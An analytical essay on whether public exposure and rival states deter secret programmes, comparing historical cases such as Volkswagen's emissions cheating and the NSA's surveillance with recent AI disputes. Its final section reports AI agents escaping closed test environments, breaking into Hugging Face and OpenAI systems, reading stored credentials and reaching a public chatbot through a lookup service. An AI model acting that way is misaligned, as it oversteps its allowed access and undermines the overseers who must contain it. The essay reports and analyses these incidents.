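For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare benefits to 2,103 Chinese county governments through official websites. About a third replied. Counties were considerably more likely to reply if the message mentioned possible collective action or a complaint to higher officials. Saying the writer was a loyal Communist Party member made no such difference. So local officials respond to pressure, especially when it might get them into trouble with their superiors.

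Public anger has also affected Chinese rules on AI. In 2020, the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms gave drivers so little time that they had to ride dangerously. The article caused an outcry, and rules that took effect in 2022 required companies to protect workers' rights when using algorithms to assign jobs and set hours. In another well-known case, the law professor Guo Bing sued a Hangzhou safari park that wanted to scan visitors' faces. A court ordered the park to delete his data, and China's highest court issued rules on commercial face recognition in 2021.

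In both cases, people objected to a company, and the government could improve its reputation by restraining that company. A secret state project would be different. China's 2021 privacy law lets state bodies collect personal information without telling people if notice would hinder the bodies' duties. Companies must register certain algorithms with the internet regulator, which publishes part of each filing, but citizens have no comparable way to examine the algorithms the army or police use.

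Censorship would also make it hard for people to act together after a leak. In a 2013 paper, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied millions of Chinese social media posts and found that censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together in protest. Hibbard's argument depends on that second kind of speech. Even if half the country privately opposed a secret AI project, each opponent might think that few others did.

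This opposition would also be hard to measure. More than 90 per cent of Chinese people say they support the government when pollsters ask directly. In a 2024 study, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so no one can tell which ones. Measured this way, support was between 50 and 70 per cent. A survey that found little Chinese concern about secret AI would therefore be weak evidence that people didn't mind it.

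This is a problem for Hibbard even in countries where public opinion works as he hoped. Even if Americans forced their government to abandon a secret project, the Chinese public probably could not do the same to theirs. An American official could use that to argue for secrecy, as Soviet officials used the supposed American weapons programme.

### Deterrence by rival states

Foreign intelligence services can intercept messages, recruit employees and break into computers whether or not a country has a free press or its citizens consent. Their governments also have a strong interest in what a rival is building. They might therefore deter a project that the rival's own public cannot stop.

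Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a great power would try to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance through a superhuman AI. A state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, and finally attack data centres or power stations if milder measures failed. Each state would know that its rivals could do this, so none would try to get far ahead. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

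They thought this kind of deterrence already existed to some extent, but wanted to make it safer. They proposed that states make clear which projects would provoke an attack and how they would escalate. They also proposed that states build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and suggested that states might eventually allow inspections.

Rivals can only sabotage what they can find and understand, however. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made this objection in a 2025 essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Spies might miss a dangerous project, or mistake an ordinary one for a bid for dominance, which could start a war. Nuclear deterrence is less prone to these mistakes, because a country has to work out who attacked it, but not whether a missile test was part of a civilian project. With AI, the decisive advance might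 be a software improvement that leaves no sign outside the building. If that improvement made progress much faster, a rival could learn about it too late.

The Soviet case supports Arnold's worry, since two of the best-funded intelligence services in the world did not understand Biopreparat until a defector explained it. AI companies may be easier to spy on because they employ people from many countries, run on networked computers and have had trouble controlling their own AI agents. But a rival that can steal a model's weights may prefer copying the project to stopping it.

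The earlier deterrence calculation suggests another difficulty when applied to a state instead of a company. With the same figures as for a developer facing a hostile public, foreign spies who raised the chance of exposure from 20 to 80 per cent would cut the necessary extra penalty from 65 to 8.75. But if rivals would sabotage the project even when it was open, the ordinary penalty would also rise. If it rose from 10 to 50, the necessary extra penalty would be 18.75, and the state would have more reason to bury its data centres and screen its staff.

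The threat of sabotage encourages openness only if states are safer when they let others inspect their AI projects. A government would have to believe that its rivals wouldn't sabotage a project that had been inspected, and those rivals would have to believe that the inspectors had seen everything. Neither the United States nor China has offered the other that kind of access to its frontier AI.

Spies also have little reason to publicize what they find. If American intelligence discovered a secret Chinese project, it might keep quiet to protect its sources, just as Britain and the United States kept quiet about Pasechnik. The project could then end, or the two governments could make a private bargain over it, without either public learning that it existed.

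## What happened when earlier secret programmes were exposed

Public exposure, unlike discovery by foreign spies, gives voters and customers a chance to react, but the results have varied widely. Six programmes from outside AI allow some comparison, including the one Hibbard took as his model.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software used clues including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen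 Violations*.

Government testers missed this because they ran the tests that the software was designed to pass. The EPA's own laboratory also tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, according to an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test how three diesels, a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW, performed in ordinary driving. The researchers published their results in May 2014.

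The results led the EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015 after they demanded an explanation, according to CARB's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA's formal notice states that Volkswagen confessed only once it was clear that the agencies would not approve its 2016 diesels for sale.

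The owners whose outrage impressed Hibbard got angry only after other people had uncovered the fraud and forced a confession. In the earlier deterrence calculation, their anger would raise L, the extra penalty for hiding, but not d, the chance of exposure.

Volkswagen's penalties were large. *EPA says VW intentionally violates clean air standards* (Associated Press, 2015) reported that the EPA had accused the company of cheating on emissions tests with about 482,000 cars. The agency later raised the number to about 590,000. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. It had already accepted a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars.

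Even after confessing, Volkswagen did not disclose everything. In November 2015 the EPA accused it of using similar software in its larger engines, and company officials only then admitted that the software was in every 3-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009. But there is no sign that Volkswagen moved the cheating elsewhere. A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for such software, which made using it risky for other carmakers too.

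Anyone could hire a Volkswagen, put measuring equipment in the boot and drive it around. Outsiders can similarly test a public chatbot, but they can't test a model that only a company's staff can use.

### The Manhattan Project

By February 1945, the American project to build an atomic bomb employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, was worried about Congress. Members had heard from their constituents about a huge, mysterious construction project with expensive housing and a great deal of waste, but could learn nothing official about its purpose. When Patterson met three of them, he said he didn't know the project's nature himself.

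In 1944, congressional leaders hid $800 million for the atomic bomb project in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste, grew suspicious, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. When Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson suggested showing him what the project had spent on land, roads and housing, which Patterson thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

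FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* describes an official history that reports more than 1,500 cases of information about the atomic bomb project reaching people who should not have had it. In 1943, several clergymen in the South alarmed investigators by preaching about the energy in uranium-235. They had read about it in a Bible college's pamphlet. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and none revealed to the public what the government was building. The project stayed secret through hundreds of leaks, whereas the earlier leak calculation treats any leak as the end of a secret.

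Soviet spies found out about the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. They first heard of British and American talk about a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. The secrecy itself was also a clue. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing much about nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him. Later, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviets details of the bomb's design from the laboratory at Los Alamos.

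American officials did not realise how much spies had learned. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, points out that as late as 1944 the Manhattan Project's internal history claimed that quick action had stopped spies from obtaining any substantial information. The Department of Energy thinks spying probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

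Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, predicts that China would find out about a secret AGI project anyway. He writes that Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did. The parallel is a good one, but the Manhattan Project did stay secret from Germany and Japan, the countries the United States was fighting.

The public learned of the Manhattan Project from President Truman, who announced it on 6 August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and about three years after the army had taken over the work. In a poll a few days later, 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the bomb and 10 per cent disapproved, according to Gallup (2005). This fits Myrick's finding that people care more about whether a secret operation succeeds than about the secrecy.

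The strongest objections came from the project's own scientists, and were about how atomic energy would be controlled in future. A bill introduced in October 1945, with the Truman administration's support, would have put soldiers as well as civilians in charge of atomic energy and made breaking its secrecy rules punishable by up to ten years in prison. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how physicists from the main laboratories went to Washington to lobby against the bill and tried to educate the public. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, and a law passed in 1946 gave civilians control.

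Disclosure changed who ran the programme, even though most of the public was content. But the government kept building bombs, and the scientists who might have objected to the original project had waited until it was over.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In the 1950s, Americans knew that their government was testing nuclear bombs, but officials played down the danger from fallout, the radioactive dust that the explosions spread. In March 1954, an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, denied that they harmed people's health and attacked its critics. But *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the commission's internal studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

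Strontium-90 began to show up in wheat and milk in 1959. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had paused their nuclear tests the previous autumn. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that by late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the pause to continue. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. In August 1963, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

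Historians disagree about how much the public contributed to this. Lawrence Wittner credits public pressure with both the 1958 pause and the treaty, according to a summary by the Wilson Center. In *Looking Back*, Wittner also gives a critical role to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the main American group against testing. Cousins eased the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's suspicions of President Kennedy and helped write the speech that restarted negotiations, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*.

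Public opinion alone would probably not have produced the treaty, according to a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books, which emphasised the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to spend less on weapons. Burr and Montford argue that one of Kennedy's central motives was to stop more countries, especially China, from getting the bomb.

The public probably mattered more to the pause than to the final treaty. Eisenhower, who was president until 1961, complained to his advisers as early as 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The treaty permitted underground tests because the negotiators, who had tried for years to ban them too, could not agree on inspections. So although the treaty banned only the tests that contaminated milk, that is weak evidence that public pressure shaped its terms.

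Tests then moved underground. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 153 American tests from 1959 to 1963 and 229 in the next five years. This somewhat overstates the increase, because the pause covered more than half of the earlier period. But about two-thirds of all 1,030 American tests came after 1963. According to The New York Review of Books, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty partly on condition that the United States would test more intensively underground.

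Few people objected. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 per cent did. A student peace group whose conventions had once attracted hundreds of delegates disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up. Boyer suggests several reasons, including that treaties seemed to have reduced the danger and that people no longer saw or heard about explosions in the open air.

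Some of the testing also became more secret. In December 1993, the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, revealed 204 underground tests that the government had never announced (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure*, 1993). They took place between 1963 and 1990 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records*). An earlier Department of Energy list included every test before the treaty, but the department had acknowledged that some tests since then were missing.

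Outsiders had found many of the missing tests. FAS reported at the time that researchers for an environmental group had identified 137 of them by January 1988, partly from earthquake records at the California Institute of Technology. Some of these tests were up to 25 years old by then.

The three countries stopped deliberately putting fallout into the air, so people who had mainly feared for their children's health still got most of what they wanted, but those who had hoped to slow the arms race got very little.

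### The Clipper chip and weakened encryption

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but allow the police to listen in. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, so that nobody could decrypt a call without both halves. The NSA designed the encryption method and kept it secret until 1998, but the government announced the chip itself, so opponents could organise against it.

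In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the Clipper chip after hearing what it did. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while preventing the police from decrypting their calls. Each call began with a block of data that identified the key, which the receiving chip verified with a 16-bit checksum. A false block therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and a computer could keep trying until one did. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government had largely given up on the plan by 1996.

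Seventeen years later, in September 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a project to influence the design of commercial products and make their encryption easier to break. The reports were based on secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *New York Times* wrote that after losing the public battle over Clipper, the agency had set out to achieve the same goal by stealth.

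The best-known example is Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency, NIST, approved in 2006. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual EC relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. If someone had chosen them so that P = eQ, and kept the number e secret, that person could use about 32 bytes of output to calculate everything the generator would produce next.

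Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated this in 2007. But they couldn't tell whether anyone knew e, and the method remained an official standard for six more years. Within a week of the 2013 reports, NIST advised people to stop using it, and it dropped the method the following year.

The NSA has never confirmed that it knew e. American intelligence had also secretly weakened encryption long before Clipper's defeat, so the defeat does not fully explain the covert work. In 1970, the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, and rigged many of them. The full story did not come out until 2020. Clipper's defeat probably gave the NSA a stronger reason to work covertly, but the agency might have done much of this anyway.

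### Total Information Awareness

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began developing software to search people's credit card, medical, travel and police records for terrorists. It called the programme Total Information Awareness, or TIA. The programme was hardly secret. It had a website and a logo with the Latin for "knowledge is power", according to TeachPrivacy. DARPA opened the office that ran TIA in January 2002, but few people noticed the programme until that November, when newspapers described it and the columnist William Safire attacked it in the *New York Times*.

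DARPA renamed Total Information Awareness "Terrorism Information Awareness", but this did not save the programme. On 24 September 2003, House and Senate negotiators agreed to end its funding and close its office. They let some of its projects continue under other offices and agencies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*.

In February 2006, the public learned where some of the Total Information Awareness (TIA) projects had gone. At a public hearing that month, Senator Ron Wyden asked the heads of the intelligence agencies whether several of the projects had moved to their agencies. General Michael Hayden, who had recently left the NSA, offered to answer in private. Democracy Now! later broadcast the exchange. Three weeks after the hearing, National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) used documents and intelligence sources to report that the research had moved to a group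 that built technology mainly for the NSA. PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games* reported that a $19 million contract for the central prototype had a new name, "Basketball".

Section 8131 of the 2004 defence spending act stopped TIA's funding but made an exception for certain counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex. Congress had therefore authorised some of the work in secret, so PR Watch made the agencies sound more defiant than they were when it wrote that officials had moved and renamed TIA instead of ending it as lawmakers had directed. The act allowed agencies to use those tools only abroad or against people who were not US citizens. The protesters had won a restriction that might have mattered to them, but they had no way to check whether anyone obeyed it.

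### The NSA's phone records

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In May 2006, *USA Today* reported that the agency was building a huge database of these records. Two of the phone companies it named denied taking part, and the collection continued. A secret court began approving it that month.

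Some members of Congress knew about the programme but could not legally discuss it. In 2011, Senator Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from restricted disclosure that this was wrong, but he could only hint at the facts in public.

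On 5 June 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret court order, obtained from Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Unlike in 2006, nobody could plausibly deny that the records were being collected. Public opinion took longer to change. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data fell from 50 per cent in July 2013 to 40 per cent in January 2014.

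Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015, and the NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk that November. Public anger was only part of the reason. A federal appeals court had ruled in May that the law did not authorise the programme. The relevant section of the law was also due to expire, so the programme would have ended if Congress had done nothing. In July 2013, soon after Snowden's revelations, the House had rejected a proposal to defund the programme by 217 votes to 205.

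Under the new law, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular suspects. The NSA still collected more than 500 million records from 40 targets in 2017, though many were duplicates. It stopped using the system by early 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to have, and the legal authority for the system lapsed in 2020.

There is little public evidence that the NSA moved the bulk collection of domestic phone records elsewhere, but it had done something similar with email. It closed its bulk programme for American email records in 2011, partly because it could meet some of the same needs under other legal powers, according to a report by the agency's inspector general that the *New York Times* obtained through a lawsuit. That happened before Snowden's leak, so exposure did not cause it.

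### How the six cases compare

| Case | How long it stayed hidden | How it came out | Public reaction | Sanction | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | About 7 years | Independent road tests, then pressure from regulators | Outrage | Guilty plea after 16 months, with $4.3 billion in penalties | None known |
| Manhattan Project | About 3 years | The president announced it | 85% approved of using the bomb | None, but civilians took control by law a year later | None, as nobody stopped the work |
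| Nuclear fallout | Tests known, but officials denied the danger for years | Sick fishermen and outside scientists | Mass campaign | Partial ban 9 years after the fishermen fell ill | Tests moved underground, 204 of them in secret |
| Encryption | Clipper announced, Dual EC under suspicion after 1 year and in the news after 7 | Government announcement, then Snowden's documents | 80% opposed Clipper | Government gave up Clipper after about 3 years and Dual EC within a year | Probable, though covert work also came before Clipper |
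| Total Information Awareness | Public, but little noticed for 10 months | Newspaper articles | Outcry | Congress cut off funding after 10 months | Some projects continued, hidden for over 2 years |
| NSA phone records | Almost 12 years, with a disputed report after less than 5 | Snowden's documents | Approval fell slowly | Congress ended bulk collection by law after 2 years | Little evidence |

Measurements, documents or a crew who had fallen ill exposed the secret in each of these cases, rather than a general public demand for openness. Public reaction mattered afterwards, most of all when somebody already had the power to act on it, such as a regulator who could keep cars off the market.

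Displacement seems to depend on whether the people in charge still wanted what the programme had given them. Generals still wanted better warheads after 1963, and intelligence agencies still wanted to read encrypted messages and search for terrorists, so they found less visible ways to do so. By contrast, the phone records were of little use. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an official watchdog, reported in 2014 that it could not find any case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but a frontier AI model would be extremely useful to whoever had it, so a ban aimed at one project or company would give its owners a strong reason to continue somewhere else.

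Like Grimes's three leaks, these six cases leave out programmes that are still secret, so they make exposure look more likely and faster than it is. If 100 secret programmes start in the same year, and each one still hidden has a 5 per cent chance of exposure every year, about 64 will have been exposed after 20 years. A historian who could study only those 64 would find that they stayed secret for about nine years on average. The average for all 100 is 20 years, because the other 36 will stay secret much longer. Biopreparat, which stayed secret for some 15 years before its first important defector, might easily have been one of those 36.

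Programmes that drew little reaction when exposed are harder to remember than those that led to some punishment, so this set of famous cases probably also overstates how often sanctions follow exposure.

Even these delays are long compared with the time an AI project might take. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo's group, about nine months pass between the first AI that programs better than any human and one that is far better than humans at everything. If a real project moved that fast and stayed hidden for half as long as the Manhattan Project, it would be finished before the public heard of it.

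Early exposure might not be enough either. Congress took ten months to defund TIA, and every other new law that restrained one of these programmes took longer. Officials who already had the necessary authority acted much faster. NIST warned people against using Dual EC within days, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic turn off two models. A government that already had such powers might stop a project in time if it learned of it early, but one that had to pass a law first probably would not.

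If Hibbard was right that AI will improve slowly, there might be time for a scandal to develop as slowly as Volkswagen's did, but perhaps not as slowly as the one over the NSA's phone records.

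## What public pressure has changed in AI

Employees have refused to work on AI projects, shareholders have voted on them, prominent scientists have signed statements against them, customers have switched to competitors, and towns have rejected data centres. Something usually changed afterwards, but it is often hard to tell whether public pressure caused the change or how long it lasted.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

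The Pentagon announced Project Maven in 2017, but Google's part in it became public only in March 2018, when Gizmodo reported it after employees had discussed it on an internal mailing list. More than 3,000 employees soon signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. Leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff expected the work to bring in $15 million at first and eventually $250 million a year.

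In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google's staff were very probably the main reason it gave up the contract. No court or regulator had intervened, and few of Google's customers had complained. But losing the contract also cost Google little, since its parent company had revenue of more than $110 billion the year before. When Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that October, it cited its new principles but also admitted that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

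Maven is the best evidence for Hibbard's premise that good developers will refuse to work in secret. It also clearly shows displacement, because other contractors took over, most prominently the data company Palantir. In May 2025, the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion.

Google's own limits lasted less than seven years. In February 2025, it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, and two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That December, the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model on a new AI platform for its three million staff. Google's employees had also become less able to stop such work. In April 2024, the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

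### Dragonfly

In August 2018, The Intercept used leaked documents to reveal Dragonfly, a Google search app for China that would have blocked websites and searches the Chinese government disliked. Google had hidden the project from all but a few hundred of its roughly 88,000 employees. About 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information they needed to make ethical decisions about their work, and Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned.

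Pichai still defended the project that autumn, while American politicians, including Vice President Mike Pence, called for Google to end it. In December, The Intercept reported that Google's privacy staff had been furious to learn that engineers were working out what to censor by using search data from a Chinese website the company owned. Google cut off the engineers' access to the data, and much of the work stopped. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project.

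There is no good evidence that Google restarted Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China. Besides facing protests, the company lacked Chinese approval to launch the app, and relations between the US and China were getting worse. This may be why Google didn't revive Dragonfly, even though it didn't keep its limits on military AI. Military AI also became much more valuable after 2018, unlike a censored search engine in China. The Chinese government had little need for Dragonfly, because its citizens already had censored search engines.

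### Amazon's shareholders and face recognition

Investors have achieved less. In May 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union published records obtained from local governments showing that Amazon was marketing its face-recognition software, Rekognition, to police forces. A year later, activist shareholders proposed that Amazon stop selling the software to governments unless the board found that it posed no threat to civil rights. The proposal won 2.4 per cent of the vote. A milder proposal, for an independent study of the risks, won about 27 per cent.

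In June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. Investors had asked for something similar and lost the vote, so the protests are a much better explanation than investor pressure. Amazon may also have wanted to wait for Congress to set rules, as it said at the time. In January 2024, reporters noticed that the Justice Department's AI inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons, though Amazon's ban covered only face matching in criminal investigations.

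Shareholders have even less chance at Google, where the founders control about half the votes. Investors in a private company can refuse to give it more money, but those who know about a secret project probably stand to profit from it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government was about what an AI system is used for, which is what Hibbard wanted the public to know. Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the military under a contract worth up to $200 million, but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

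The two sides argued about this in private until press reports in February revealed the dispute. The reports also revealed that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

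Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI nevertheless announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. Claude then became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US deletions of ChatGPT's app almost quadrupled in a day. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a clause against deliberately using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

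This was an unusually fast response to customers. But OpenAI's staff were complaining too, and Altman had told them before the deal that he shared Anthropic's limits, so he may have wanted clearer terms anyway. Because OpenAI published only parts of the contract, outsiders couldn't check how much protection the new clause gave. Anthropic had taken its position before the public heard about it, so the new customers who rewarded that decision didn't cause it.

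They could not protect Anthropic from the government, either. In August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. But in September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block uses it disliked.

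The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that Congress had not written the law to punish a contractor for being upfront about its restrictions. If she is right, the ruling gives AI companies a bad incentive, because a company that openly refuses a military use risks losing all its military work, while one that quietly agrees keeps its contracts and may never have to explain itself to its customers. In terms of the earlier calculation, this time the government, rather than a hostile public, has raised the penalty for openness.

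### Residents and data centres

Local opposition has had the largest measurable effect on the AI industry. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts projects that local opponents blocked or delayed. The security and intelligence firm 10a Labs runs the tracker (PYMNTS, *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*). Below, the 2025 number of projects comes from Osmonbekov (*'Clearly, people hate data centers'*, 2026), and the latest quarter's number comes from TechSpot (*AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

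| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

In these figures, a delay of a few months counts the same as a cancellation, and a project that stays on hold might appear in two quarters, so adding the rows together could count it twice. A project that faces local opposition may also be delayed by the wait for a power connection. In Texas, the main grid operator had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections in August, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and it cannot meet them all.

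Politicians have noticed the public's opposition to AI data centres. Osmonbekov reports that local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states by July. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. In August, Pennsylvania's governor took AI data centres off a fast-track permit programme. Altman told *Time* that people clearly hate data centres, "right now, at least".

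But a town's refusal isn't always final. The board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted against a huge data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, the township settled within weeks, and construction could begin less than two months after the vote, according to *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI can also build in many other places. In the same month as Altman's interview, it agreed to secure about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in southern Ohio. A company that needs chips sooner can rent them, as Anthropic did in May at the Memphis data centre whose gas turbines had already caused protests.

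Since residents mostly object to electricity bills, water use and noise, a developer could satisfy them by paying for its own power station and using less water, and then run whatever it liked on the computers. Some opponents worry about what the computers are for, but they have little information. Goldman, who has visited five affected communities, found Facebook groups calling data centres "military bases" and tools for "population control". She blames this partly on opaque planning. If a company told its neighbours what a site was for, they could debate that use instead of guessing, though they might still not believe the company.

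This pressure can slow AI as a whole, including any secret projects that need new buildings, but it does not single out the secret ones. It also gives developers a reason to ask for the secrecy agreements that many local officials have signed.

### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

OpenAI's troubles in 2026 are a better test of whether exposure changes a company's conduct, because people inside the company had known some of what came out for months. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI spent weeks reconstructing what had happened. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, describe the company's report of 26 August, which disclosed that by 26 May, about six weeks before the attack began, an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet from a supposedly closed test environment. OpenAI conceded that the early signs could have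 led it to respond sooner. If it had told outsiders in May, security researchers could have asked why the tests were still running.

The public also heard about the first pause after it was over. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

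Public anger after the Hugging Face attack may have encouraged the pause, but OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to pause. Metz and Stone report that the agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's research systems, where they read nearly 1,000 stored passwords and access keys and replaced a trusted piece of software with their own. Any company would want to fix that before continuing. The new monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of the amount used by the activity it monitors.

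OpenAI was quicker to tell the public about Astra. On 7 August it told reporters that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, and that it would slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's own safety framework required this. It released Astra 27 days later.

By September, Altman was discussing a joint slowdown with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the incidents. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. OpenAI might therefore give up less by training fewer models, since it could use some of the chips to serve customers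 it would otherwise turn away.

The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. An agent that was not supposed to have internet access could still reach a service that looks up website addresses, and used it to send messages to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later. It resumed training on 1 October, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, but decided not to train the model involved any further.

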